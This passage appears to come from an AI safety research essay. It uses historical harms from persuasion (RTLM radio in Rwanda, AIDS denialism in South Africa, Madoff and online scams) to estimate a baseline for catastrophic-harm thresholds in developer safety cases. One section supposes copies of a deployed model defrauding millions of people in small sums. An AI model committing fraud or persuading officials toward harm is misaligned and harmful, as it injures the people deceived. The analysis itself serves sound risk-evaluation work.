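Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that errors in predicting a village's own radio reception could account for only part of the apparent effect of reception in neighboring villages. Such errors alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.16, well below the bottom of his confidence interval, 0.53. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the effect spread because the broadcasts won over some local hardliners, who then went from village to village and recruited others in person.

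Adding spillovers multiplies the militia effect by almost four, so a study that followed only the people within range of the station would have found about a quarter of the militiamen it produced. An experiment that measures AI influence by how far a conversation moves the person in it also misses spillovers, as do estimates for online content that multiply an audience by an effect per viewer. The size of the multiplier doesn't transfer to these cases, however, because Rwanda in 1994 had militias organised down to the village, and Yanagizawa-Drott found no clear multiplier among civilians outside them.

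### From perpetrators to deaths

If RTLM's broadcasts produced 10% of the perpetrators, they may have caused more or less than 10% of the deaths. Some defendants had killed many people, while others had killed nobody and were tried for serious assaults. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* attributes 25% of the violent crimes to 11% of the people. RTLM had its largest proportional effect on militiamen, who were better armed than civilians and probably did most of the killing.

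Suppose that each militia defendant killed *w* times as many people as each civilian defendant, and that those whom the radio recruited killed as many as the others in their category. The station's share of the deaths is then

(22,428*w* + 28,317) / (77,269*w* + 432,557).

The share is 10% if *w* is 1 and 17% if *w* is 5. As *w* grows, the share approaches 29%, the figure for militias alone. Nobody has measured *w*. *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide* (Rogall, 2015) assumed the value of 5 in a calculation about militiamen sent out from the cities.

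Converting the share into a number of deaths requires an estimate of the total toll. *Contested Counting* (McDoom, 2020) estimated that 491,000 to 522,000 Tutsi died, by subtracting 278,000 to 309,000 survivors from a Tutsi population of about 800,000 on the eve of the genocide. Both inputs are open to dispute. The 1991 census seems to have undercounted Tutsi, some of whom probably passed as Hutu to avoid discrimination, so McDoom took the Tutsi share of the population from local registers. *Rwanda* (Verpoorten, 2014) used a similar baseline but allowed for as few as 150,000 survivors, which gave 512,000 to 662,000 deaths.

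McDoom also reviews the outlying figures. Christian Davenport and Allan Stam put the number of Tutsi dead as low as 206,000, from a baseline that McDoom considers much too small. The Rwandan government's count of 1,006,031 would require far more Tutsi to have lived in the country than he thinks possible. The table applies the three shares to this range and uses Human Rights Watch's early estimate of 507,000 in place of the middle of McDoom's own range.

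| Tutsi deaths | Equal killing (9.9%) | Militiamen killed five times as many (17%) | Militiamen did all the killing (29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206,000 | 20,000 | 35,000 | 60,000 |
| 507,000 | 50,000 | 87,000 | 147,000 |
| 662,000 | 66,000 | 114,000 | 192,000 |
| 1,006,000 | 100,000 | 173,000 | 292,000 |

Yanagizawa-Drott made only the simplest of these conversions. He assumed that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which gave an estimate of about 50,000 deaths, and he called the assumption speculative.

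There are good reasons to think this estimate overstates the radio's influence. The formula counts additional victims for every extra killer, but someone killed by a recruit might otherwise have been killed by another attacker the next day. In a village where the militia was going to kill every Tutsi it could find, forty more attackers may have added few deaths. RTLM may also have recruited many of its killers in places with relatively few potential victims, since its signal was better in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived, and its effect on individual violence was weaker where Tutsi made up more of the population.

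### Availability and listening

Gordon Danning (2018) objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that Yanagizawa-Drott had data only on who could receive RTLM, not on who listened, which is what matters. The two may differ a lot. About 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of the population had RTLM reception. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying radios into the fields and listening in groups, and Rwandans farmed on slopes, where reception was better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then climbed down and told a crowd what he had heard.

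This weakness doesn't clearly mean that the true effect was smaller than estimated. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the gap between those villages and the others understates RTLM's effect. Random errors in predicted reception would also tend to shrink the estimated direct effect. A systematic error would be more damaging. Terrain affected where families settled as well as where the signal reached, and Danning notes that this could bias the estimate. The transmitters' relative power is also in some doubt. Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from a government agency, gives the one on Mount Muhe ten times the power of the one in Kigali, but a technician told the UN tribunal for Rwanda that the Muhe transmitter was the weaker of the two.

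Danning also ran his own test, fitting the model to three quarters of the villages and using it to predict violence in the rest, over 100 random splits of the data. Given two villages, the model picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time with the radio variable and 64.5% without it. In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a post for FIRE, the free-speech group that employed him, he reasons that a variable that doesn't help prediction is unlikely to be a cause.

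That inference is too hasty, because the test is good evidence against a dominant effect of radio but provides little evidence about a 10% one. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is exactly right, a typical difference in reception changes participation by about 12%, while the number of defendants per village has a standard deviation of about 85% of its mean. Differences in reception would therefore seldom determine which of two villages was more violent.

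The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, whose work Danning cites, found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing when she compared whole communes. But comparing communes leaves out the differences between neighbouring villages that made the original design credible. Danning himself calls the 10% figure relatively modest and accepts that some broadcasts helped killers find their victims.

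### Words in a setting made for killing

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus doubts the popular view that radio drove the genocide. He finds that most of the killing happened before early May, whereas the most inflammatory broadcasts on record are mainly from mid-May onwards. He also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. Of the 176 who answered whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% said it had not, and none called it their most important reason. Most had joined after a local authority, a group of violent men or, less often, someone else asked them face to face. Straus concludes that the effects of radio were real but "marginal and conditional", and depended on a civil war, a strong local state and a long history of ethnic classification.

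His numbers are easier to reconcile with a 10% share than he suggests. If 15% of perpetrators say radio led them to take part, quite possibly 10% would have stayed at home without it. The survey also can't detect spillovers. A man whose neighbours came to his door would truthfully answer that they had recruited him, even if they had got the idea from RTLM.

Straus's point about context still holds. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a blog post on an earlier draft of the study, observed that a local effect cannot disprove his point. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the effect of differences in RTLM reception within a country where the militias, the war and the government's support for killing were already in place. Some of RTLM's influence came directly from these conditions. Its message that Hutus who refused to kill were accomplices of the enemy was a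 credible threat, because soldiers and militias were killing Hutus who resisted. The genocide raises the same question as Jonestown and the Taiping Rebellion, which is whether an event with so many weapons already at hand belongs in the reference class.

Rogall's work shows how large the other causes were. Using rainfall that slowed the militias' trucks on dirt tracks, he estimates that each armed man who arrived in a village led to 7.3 more civilian perpetrators. He calculates that stopping about 50,000 such men would have cut the number of perpetrators by 83%. Other causes could still account for more than the remaining 17%, because attributable shares can add up to more than 100%. A single death may have required both a broadcast and a truckload of militiamen, and removing either would have prevented it. Rogall also found no sign that militiamen mattered less where more Hutus owned radios,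 and infers that propaganda could not have replaced them. His estimate is too imprecise to settle this, but it is a reason to doubt that RTLM's broadcasts would have done comparable damage without armed men to act on them.

### A country without the station

Even a perfect local estimate would leave *D*₀ unknown. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within the same commune, which removed anything that affected all of them equally. Straus thinks it plausible that RTLM helped the hardliners win the struggle for power in Kigali. If it did, it harmed every village, including those out of range. The regression would miss that harm, and the true share could be far above 10%.

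The share could also be lower. Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that his calculation ignores how political leaders would have responded to the station's absence. They might have used Radio Rwanda or travelled more. In Maraba, a commune with poor reception, the violence started almost two weeks after the president's death and one day after his successor visited. Most of the local Tutsi were dead within four days.

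So this one event could give very different values of *H*. The value is near zero if other recruiters would have incited the same killings without the station, about 50,000 by Yanagizawa-Drott's simplest conversion, and 500,000 to a million if the whole death toll counts. There is some case for the top of the range, because RTLM was not the only persuader. The men who went from house to house recruiting killers also talked people into violence, though they often used threats as well. A bound on the harm from all persuasion would have to include the harm they caused.

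The cautious choice for a safety case is to attribute the whole death toll to persuasion. Scholars usually show caution by attributing less to a cause until someone proves more, but in a safety case, attributing less to persuasion lowers *H* and makes the model look safer. Uncertainty about the share therefore has to count against the developer. Using the whole toll also avoids having to estimate *D*₀. The drawback is that, with 507,000 deaths and a threshold of 2,000, the scale multiplier *m* has to be below 0.004.

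The argument still fails with the measured share, because at 50,000 deaths *m* must still be below 0.04. Even the bottom of the two-standard-deviation range, 1.6% of the perpetrators, corresponds to about 8,000 deaths if each perpetrator killed the same number of people. A model exactly as harmful as RTLM would stay under the threshold only if the station caused less than 0.4% of the deaths, and neither Danning nor Straus has shown that its share was that small.

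## AIDS denial in South Africa and the deaths from persuading a government

South Africa's AIDS policy around the year 2000 would count even if a developer tried to keep *H* small by leaving out every event that involved weapons. That rule would exclude Jonestown, the Taiping Rebellion and Rwanda, where armed men did at least some of the killing. In South Africa, a handful of scientists without soldiers or political office argued that HIV was harmless. The president took them seriously, and his government held back the drugs that treat the infection. By the best-known estimate, more than 330,000 people died early because of the government's decisions.

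### The president's doubts

By 2000 the evidence that HIV causes AIDS had been conclusive for years, but a small group of dissidents rejected it. The best known, the Berkeley biologist Peter Duesberg, held that HIV is a passenger virus, which infects people without making them ill. On this view, Africans diagnosed with AIDS really had ordinary tuberculosis, pneumonia or gut infections, and antiretrovirals, the drugs that stop HIV from multiplying, would be poisoning them without any benefit.

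A combination of three antiretrovirals can keep a patient alive for years, and a short course around birth makes a mother less likely to infect her baby. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki was under pressure to supply one of these drugs, AZT, for both purposes. He announced that it was dangerous and that the government would not provide it, then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. In 2000 he set up an advisory panel whose members included Duesberg and another dissident, David Rasnick, according to *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that year that HIV causes AIDS.

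The government restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug for mothers and newborns that it could have had free for five years. It also obstructed a $72 million grant to KwaZulu-Natal province from the Global Fund, an international funder of health programmes. *AIDS Policy in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (Nattrass, 2005) describes how campaigners and some of Mbeki's own party resisted. The Constitutional Court ruled in favour of a national programme to protect babies. The public treatment programme began only in 2004, and even then the health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, kept calling the drugs poison and promoting garlic, lemon juice and beetroot.

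There is no sign that anyone meant to kill. The philosopher Peter Singer, in Project Syndicate's *The Tragic Cost of Being Unscientific*, blames Mbeki for the deaths but grants that he seems to have believed the drugs were toxic.

### Multiplying deaths by a gap in coverage

Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared the treatment that patients received from 2000 to 2005 with what the country could reasonably have provided. In symbols, their calculation is

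*L* = Σ *A*ₜ(*f*ₜ − *c*ₜ),

where *L* is the number of lives lost, *A*ₜ is the number of AIDS deaths in year *t*, *c*ₜ is the share of people needing treatment who got it, and *f*ₜ is the share who could have got it.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Treated | Could have been treated | Gap | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 2% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 7% | 18,900 |
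| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 17% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 27% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 30% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 27% | 86,400 |
| Total | 1,760,000 | | | | 334,300 |

The death figures come from UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, and the treatment figures come from UNAIDS and the World Health Organization. The column for feasible treatment is a judgment. Drug prices had been falling steeply since 1999, and foreign money was becoming available. Botswana and Namibia had epidemics and resources per person similar to South Africa's, and by 2005 they were treating 85% and 71% of the people who needed it. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that South Africa could have reached only 50%.

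A "lost life" in this calculation is a death that came early. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that treatment adds 6.7 years of life on average, an estimate for patients who start late in the disease, so 334,300 deaths amount to about 2.2 million lost years. For newborns, they used a trial in which nevirapine cut transmission by 47% and estimated about 35,500 avoidable infections and another 1.6 million lost years. The figure of 330,000 deaths excludes these children, even though the calculation assumes that an infected baby lives only three years on average.

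### The Western Cape, and a later start

A separate estimate used the Western Cape as its benchmark, a South African province that defied national policy and raised its treatment coverage from 10% in 2000 to 65% in 2007. In *AIDS and the scientific governance of medicine in post-apartheid South Africa*, Nattrass (2008) used a demographic model to estimate that the government could have prevented about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007 if the whole country had kept pace with that province.

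Her model, from the Actuarial Society of South Africa, divides the population by age, sex, province and four levels of sexual risk. Its builders adjust it until it fits survey data. Geffen and Welte (2018), in *Modelling the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) epidemic*, quote one of the builders describing the fitting of an early version as "perhaps inevitably a little more art than science".

The two totals are very close. Geffen, in *Lost benefit of ARVs in South Africa*, reports that neither team knew of the other's work, and he takes the agreement as a reason for confidence. (He was writing for the Treatment Action Campaign, which had fought the government in court.) But some of the agreement is luck, because Chigwedere's team counted six years and Nattrass nine, which makes their yearly averages about 56,000 and 38,000. The estimates support a toll in the hundreds of thousands, but they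 don't justify much confidence in the first digit.

Chigwedere and colleagues tested some of their assumptions. With a maximum coverage of 40%, the total fell to 226,800, and with 70% it rose to 503,300. They did not vary the starting date, which matters at least as much. Botswana launched its national programme only in December 2001, which does not show that South Africa could have started in 2000. The table below keeps their figures for deaths and actual treatment and changes only the feasible programme.

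| Feasible programme | Lives lost, 2000–2005 |
|---|---|
| As published, from 5% in 2000 to 50% in 2005 | 334,300 |
| Same climb, starting one year later | 193,400 |
| Same climb, starting two years later | 80,500 |
| Start in 2002, rising steadily to Botswana's 85% in 2005 | about 540,000 |

A two-year delay removes three quarters of the toll. But a country that started as late as Botswana and then expanded as quickly would have saved more people than in the published estimate. Botswana is much smaller, and it's hard to say whether South Africa could have matched its pace.

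### How much of the delay the dissidents caused

These estimates cover the harm caused by the government's decisions. Nobody has measured how much of that harm is attributable to the dissidents, which would require estimating what would have happened if Mbeki had never come across their claims.

Mail & Guardian's *Mbeki Aids policy led to 330 000 deaths, says study* (2008) describes Mbeki as influenced by maverick scientists. But he attacked AZT before he publicly questioned HIV's role in AIDS and before the panel met, so the dissidents may have given him arguments for a position he already held. The government also portrayed AIDS drugs as a conspiracy by large pharmaceutical companies, and someone who suspected that could have resisted the drugs without any theory about the virus.

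Treatment also faced practical obstacles. It was expensive at first, and a programme needs clinics and tests as well as pills. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017) found in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends* that until 2005 most adults who died of HIV had never been diagnosed. Free drugs alone would not have reached them. Mbeki was also not responsible for all of the silence around the disease, which *'Condoms cause AIDS'* traces to conventions about how people may speak of causes of death rather than to his views.

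But cost cannot explain why a government would restrict a free drug or obstruct a grant, so those two decisions are the best evidence that beliefs about the drugs made a difference. Mbeki may have got those beliefs from Duesberg in person, from other dissidents or from something he read. The source affects how much blame Duesberg deserves, but it matters much less for a bound on persuasion, which has to cover all of these sources.

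Suppose that cost and logistics would have delayed the programme by two years whatever Mbeki believed, and that false beliefs caused the rest of the delay. Persuasion then caused 80,500 deaths, and with a threshold of 2,000 deaths the scale multiplier *m* has to be below 0.025. If persuasion caused all 334,300 deaths, *m* has to be below 0.006. The argument would work only if the dissidents had almost no effect on policy. That is possible, since Mbeki might have acted the same way without them, but a developer would have to prove it.

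### The challenge to the death toll

The dissidents deny that there were any such deaths. Duesberg, Mandrioli and colleagues (2011), in *AIDS since 1984*, objected that South Africa's official statistics recorded only about 10,000 HIV deaths a year, a thirtieth of the number in Chigwedere's calculation. They also argued that the population had grown by 3 million between 2000 and 2005, on the same steady trend as before, which they thought impossible if a new virus was killing 300,000 people a year. According to AIDSTruth's *Elsevier retracts Duesberg’s AIDS Denialist article*, the journal that had published Chigwedere's study rejected an earlier reply by Duesberg and others, and the publisher of a second journal accepted it and then retracted it.

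The population argument fails on the dissidents' own figures. Their table shows that the population grew by 2.4 million from 2000 to 2005, not 3 million, and by 5 million from 1980 to 1985. Falling birth rates may explain much of that slowdown, so it does not prove that AIDS was killing people. But a population can keep growing despite hundreds of thousands of AIDS deaths, as long as births outnumber total deaths. Geffen and Welte note that an insurance company's model had predicted in the early 1990s that many young adults would die and that the population would grow more slowly but not shrink.

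The figure of 10,000 comes from death certificates, which often fail to record HIV as the cause of death. *Record-linkage comparison of verbal autopsy and routine civil registration death certification* matched official records in a rural district with interviews about how each person had died, and found that the records gave the wrong cause for 89% of HIV deaths. Doctors often wrote down tuberculosis or another infection, partly to spare families the stigma. *Can verbal autopsies be used on a national scale?* used similar interviews across the country and attributed 22.3% of deaths to HIV, compared with 4.9% in the official statistics for 2017.

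Misattribution explains only part of the gap, because if 10,000 is 11% of the true number, the true number is about 91,000. Johnson and colleagues provide better evidence. They fitted their model to HIV surveys and to all registered deaths between the ages of 20 and 59, regardless of certified cause. Those deaths rose rapidly until 2006 and then fell. In the model, HIV caused 231,000 adult deaths in the peak year.

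Black, Sitas and colleagues (2019) reached a similar number using a different method in *HIV-attributable causes of death in the medical ward*. Doctors at a large hospital in Soweto filled in a confidential form, separate from the official one, for each of 15,725 deaths. The researchers attributed 36% of these deaths to HIV, which would mean about 257,000 HIV deaths in the whole country in 2006.

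Both results are well below the UNAIDS estimate of about 350,000 for that year, so Chigwedere's team probably started with too many deaths. If 231,000 adults had died in every year from 2000 to 2005, their formula would give about 254,000 lives lost. That is still too high for adults, because annual deaths had not yet peaked. Critics are right that the 330,000 figure relies on unreliable inputs, but a fair correction lowers it by perhaps a quarter or somewhat more, not by a factor of 30.

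### Two people in office

The dissidents needed to persuade as few as two people, the president and the health minister, whose distrust of the drugs kept them out of clinics. Dividing 334,300 deaths by two gives about 167,000 deaths for each person persuaded, compared with between 1 and 12 at Jonestown and 2,000 for each of Hong's early followers.

A ceiling based on the number of people reached would have been far below the actual death toll. Suppose an analyst in 1999 knew that the dissidents might win over 100 people in and around the South African government. Jonestown produced about 1.5 deaths for every adult Jones reached. At that rate, the analyst would have estimated 150 deaths, which is too low by a factor of more than 2,000.

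The sum has to give each person a weight according to what he or she controls:

expected deaths = Σ *pᵢdᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the chance of persuading person *i* and *dᵢ* is the number of people who die if it works. For almost everyone *dᵢ* is close to zero, but for a president deciding on medicine in a country with about 5 million infected people it can be in the hundreds of thousands. Limiting how many people a model talks to therefore does little to limit the harm if one of them runs a government.

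The compromise from the Taiping Rebellion case was to count harm only until the persuader acquires material means. It does not help here, because Duesberg and the other dissidents never acquired any. The people they persuaded already held the legal power. A developer could exclude events in which the persuaded person already held office, but would then need separate evidence that the model could not sway an official.

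Limits on the government's authority probably kept the death toll down. The Western Cape ignored the policy, the court overruled part of it, and by late 2003 the government had given way on treatment. But 55% of the lives lost in Chigwedere's calculation are from 2004 and 2005, after the government gave way. A treatment programme that starts years late takes more years to reach its patients, so people kept dying after the policy changed.

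### Deaths that nobody inflicted

Most casualty databases would not list this event, because they record wars, massacres, attacks and accidents, in which an identifiable person or thing killed the victims at a known place and time. Here a virus killed people whom a government could have treated. South Africa did not require doctors to report HIV cases, according to *Characteristics, availability and uses of vital registration and other mortality data sources*, and kept no register of them. The figure of 334,300 deaths comes only from comparing what happened with what a model implies would have happened otherwise.

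That also rules out the cautious approach available for Rwanda, which was to attribute the whole death toll to persuasion. The toll here is 1.76 million AIDS deaths, and by Chigwedere's figures about 81% of those people would have died under the better programme too. Nobody can sensibly estimate harm by omission without a counterfactual, but leaving it out because it is hard to count makes *H* too small.

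The lack of reliable mortality statistics also helped the policy survive. Mbeki cited it when a television interviewer asked him about AIDS in February 2004, saying "We do not know what [kills] South Africans," according to aidsmap's *HIV/AIDS deaths in South Africa are substantially underreported*. Chigwedere's table shows more lives lost in 2004 than in any other year it covers.

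## Madoff, online scams and bounds on financial loss

The two state laws and OpenAI's framework set thresholds for financial loss as well as deaths, so a developer also needs a value of *H* in dollars. Fraud looks like a good basis for estimating it, because victims usually hand over the money themselves after being deceived and, unlike the Taiping deaths, which nobody recorded, the payments appear in bank records.

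But a financial loss is less definite than a death. Fraud victims may recover some of their money years later, so the size of the loss depends on when it is measured. The stolen money goes to someone else, so the economy as a whole loses less than the victims do. People can also believe they have lost money that never existed, if a swindler overstated how much they had.

### Three figures for one fraud

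Bernard Madoff ran the largest Ponzi scheme on record, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. For decades he sent clients of his New York investment firm statements showing profits from trades he had never made. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, those statements showed balances totaling about $64.8 billion. Angry Bear's *Madoff’s Ponzi Scheme Final Payoff* (2025) gives this as a high estimate of the total fraud, and Chief Investment Officer's *Madoff Victim Fund Makes Final Payout* refers to an estimated $64 billion "in losses", though most of that amount was fictitious profit.

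The principal, the cash customers paid in and never got back, was much smaller. Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee who liquidated the firm, has estimated it at roughly $17 billion to $20 billion. Some customers argued that the firm owed them the balances on their last statements. A federal appeals court sided with Picard in 2011 because using those balances would have divided the remaining money according to figures Madoff had made up.

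The net loss after recoveries is smaller still. Picard has recovered more than $14 billion, much of it from investors who had taken out more than they put in. A separate US Justice Department fund paid over $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims, bringing their recovery to 93.71% of their fraud losses. If all of that recovery came from the fund, these victims lost about $4.6 billion and are still missing about $290 million. The two efforts cover some of the same victims' losses, so one can't simply subtract both amounts from the principal, but the net loss is probably a small fraction of the principal.

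A severity estimate should use the principal. The balances are too high because Madoff could have inflated them without taking any more money from investors. Using the net loss would give too low an estimate, since it subtracts money recovered after the persuasion had worked. About $2.2 billion of the Justice Department's fund for victims came from the estate of one investor, Jeffry Picower, and another $1.7 billion came from JPMorgan Chase. American courts could reach both, but they might recover far less from a fraud that moved its takings abroad in cryptocurrency. Even in the Madoff case, the fund made its first payment more than eight years after the collapse.

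Using net loss would also make the test far too easy for a developer to pass. If *H* were the $290 million that the fund's victims are still missing, a model could do three times as much damage as Madoff did to them and still pass under a $1 billion threshold. Even the principal may somewhat understate the harm, since it leaves out what the money would have earned in an honest investment.

### What victims report

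Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center totaled $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). This includes crimes such as ransomware and data breaches, in which the criminal may not have to persuade anybody. What the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud, roughly what most people mean by online scams, came to $17.7 billion. Fake investments accounted for $8.6 billion of that, and emails that trick a business into paying the wrong account for another $3 billion.

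Many victims never complain, so the true figure is higher. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to correct for this by multiplying the FBI's figures by 7.1, because a government survey from 2017 found that only about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. That gives $148.2 billion for all internet crime and $125.6 billion for fraud. The federation calls these estimates conservative because some studies find reporting rates of 4% to 5%.

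The multiplier works only if victims who don't report their losses lost as much, on average, as those who do. They almost certainly lost less, since someone who has lost only a few hundred dollars has little reason to file a federal complaint. The FBI received about 453,000 fraud complaints, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and the average loss works out to $39,000 per complaint. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), based on a random sample of American adults, found a mean loss of $5,578 and a median of $500.

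Averages from complaint data can also mislead by counting complaints that involved no loss. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) gives the average loss per victim of internet crime in 2024 as $19,372, which is the total divided by all of the nearly 860,000 complaints. Only about 256,000 of those complaints involved a loss, and the average among them was about $65,000.

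### What people tell surveys

A survey can reach victims who never complained. Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults, and 5.8% said a scammer had personally deceived them out of money in 2025. That share represents about 15 million adults in the population. Gallup multiplied this number by the victims' mean loss to estimate a total of $68 billion. It counted the amount originally lost, even if the victim later recovered some of it, just as using principal does for Madoff. Gallup describes the total as a minimum because it asked only about the costliest scam in each household.

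People reported only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, or to federal law enforcement. Dividing reported losses by that rate would multiply them by almost eight, but Gallup's total is only about four times the $16 billion reported to the FTC. The most likely explanation is that victims report big losses more often than small ones, in which case the federation's multiplier is too large.

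Surveys also have errors, which tend to inflate the estimated total. Most respondents have lost nothing, so they can only err by claiming a loss, and a mistaken claim can be any size. Scaling the answers up to a whole country then multiplies the mistake.

New Zealand's loss estimates show how large this effect can be. The online safety charity Netsafe and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed non-profit, put the country's scam losses at NZ$3 billion in 2025 and NZ$503.5 million in 2026. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) attributes the fall to a change of method, since about as many people had encountered a scam as before. The new total is based on the 90 of 1,180 respondents who said they had lost money. Each respondent represents about 3,400 adults, so one person who wrongly claimed to have lost NZ$100,000 would add about NZ$345 million.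 Even without such an error, the 95% range is NZ$255.7 million to NZ$751.2 million.

The alliance now asks people to confirm large losses, and discards any loss bigger than a year's household income unless the respondent can explain it. One reason it gives in *Measuring What Matters* is that victims may confuse promised profits with actual losses, which is also the mistake in counting Madoff's balances as a $64 billion loss. Estimates from the older method look badly inflated. Inside Government's *New report details NZ’s $265 million fraud bill* (2025) says twelve New Zealand banks recorded $265 million in reported fraud over a year, less than a tenth of the survey estimate for that year. The banks' figure excludes fraud that customers didn't report, so the true loss was probably between the two.

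Surveys can also underestimate total losses, because a sample of 5,000 is very unlikely to include anyone who lost $50 million. If a few enormous losses make up much of the total, most surveys will miss them, and the occasional survey that includes one of these victims will give an estimate that is far too high.

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's 2025 report put global scam losses at $442 billion across 42 countries. Of the 46,000 people surveyed, 23% said they had lost money. The alliance's estimate the year before was $1.03 trillion. In Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%*, Eric Priezkalns attacked the alliance for not explaining the drop and pointed out that Feedzai, its partner on both reports, sells fraud-prevention software. He concluded that nobody should use the data until someone has found out what went wrong.

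That is slightly overstated, because other figures provide a rough check. Under the stricter method, *Global State of Scams* (2026) found that only 9% of people had lost money, so $442 billion is probably too high. But the alliance's 2026 estimate for 13 Asian markets alone is $136.5 billion, and adding Gallup's $68 billion for the United States gives just over $200 billion. Global losses of $200 billion to $440 billion a year seem plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

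### One fraud or a year of them

The global scam industry therefore takes 10 to 26 times as much in a year as Madoff took in total. The gap per year is even larger, because his scheme ran for decades. A developer has to decide whether to compare one AI model running as many copies to Madoff or to the whole scam industry.

There is a reasonable case for basing the bound on the single fraud. California's law requires the harm to come from a single incident, and a year of scams by unrelated gangs is not one incident in any ordinary sense. If separate crimes could be added together, every country with more than 50 murders a year would count as having an annual catastrophe. A model that committed fraud would also compete with human scammers for the same victims, so some of its takings would replace theirs rather than add to the total.

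But a model with many copies is much more like the scam industry than like Madoff. His fraud depended on one man's reputation and one firm's paperwork, and the Justice Department's fund paid about 41,000 victims. Scammers took money from about 15 million Americans in 2025, by Gallup's estimate, mostly in small sums. Copies of a model could also take small sums from many people, with no single theft near a billion dollars. Unlike thefts by separate human gangs, these would all have the same model as a common cause.

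The yearly total seems the better choice for a safety case, because the developer has to account for everything the model does during a deployment, and the largest single fraud is a poor guide to the losses from many frauds at once. The single fraud fits California's wording better, though a court might well treat thousands of thefts by copies of one model as one incident.

The table shows how much depends on this choice. It sets OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the lowest natural reading of that phrase.

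| Comparison | *H* | Largest *m*, threshold $1 billion | Largest *m*, threshold $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff, principal (upper estimate) | $20 billion | 0.05 | 10 |
| Madoff, fictitious balances | $64.8 billion | 0.015 | 3.1 |
| US online fraud in 2025, reported to the FBI | $17.7 billion | 0.056 | 11 |
| US scams in 2025, Gallup | $68 billion | 0.015 | 2.9 |
| Global scams in a year, low | $200 billion | 0.005 | 1 |
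| Global scams in a year, high | $442 billion | 0.002 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of $1 billion, the argument fails in every row. A model would cross that threshold if it accounted for just 0.2% to 0.5% of the world's scam losses, and the developer would have to show that it couldn't reach that share.

A model would have to do ten times the damage of the worst Ponzi scheme on record to reach the higher threshold of $200 billion, so a developer that uses a single fraud as its baseline has some room below the threshold. A tenfold safety margin would use up all of that room, and using a yearly total as the baseline would remove most or all of it. Measured by yearly total, human scammers already cause what OpenAI would call severe harm, which suggests that the company had a different kind of event in mind when it set the threshold.

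### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI first counted AI separately in its report for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. This was about 7% of all reported losses from investment scams.

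The figure depends on what victims wrote in their complaints. Someone who received a well-written message or a call in a cloned voice may not know that software produced it, and the FBI has said the figures may be too low. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls $893 million a floor, but it might not be one, because a complaint could mention AI for other reasons, such as when the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program. AI also did not cause all of the counted losses, since many of the same scammers would have robbed some of the same people without it.

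The Consumer Federation of America multiplies the count by 7.1 to estimate losses of $6.3 billion. This has the same problem of assuming that victims who don't report lose as much as those who do. It also corrects only for victims who did not report, not for those who reported but never noticed the AI. In a survey of 21,000 adults by the financial data company LSEG (2026), one in five said they had encountered an AI-enabled scam, but this measures what people believe they saw, and many of them will have lost nothing.

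The count and the estimate put AI-related losses in the United States on opposite sides of the $1 billion threshold. Neither figure shows that any one model caused losses that large, because the complaints cover many offenders, who presumably used many different tools, and humans probably ran most of the scams.

In the FBI's data, complaints that mention AI report average losses of about $40,000, almost the same as the $39,000 for online fraud in general. This is a rough comparison, but it shows no sign yet that AI makes the typical reported fraud larger. AI could still be making fraud more common, but a single year of data can't show whether it is.

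## Estimating the tail from a few historical events

Jonestown, the Taiping Rebellion, Rwanda and South Africa each give a value of *H*, but a tail estimate also has to cover events larger than any of these. Statistical methods for extrapolating to larger events work tolerably well with thousands of past events but hardly at all with four.

### The chance of a new record

Suppose an analyst has a list of *n* past events and knows only that past and future events are independent draws from one distribution. (Whether harm from AI would come from the same distribution as harm from humans is a separate question.) The next event is as likely as any of the others to be the largest of the *n* + 1, so the chance that it breaks the record is

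1/(*n* + 1).

Over the next *k* events, the largest of all *n* + *k* is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, so the chance of a new record is

*k*/(*n* + *k*).

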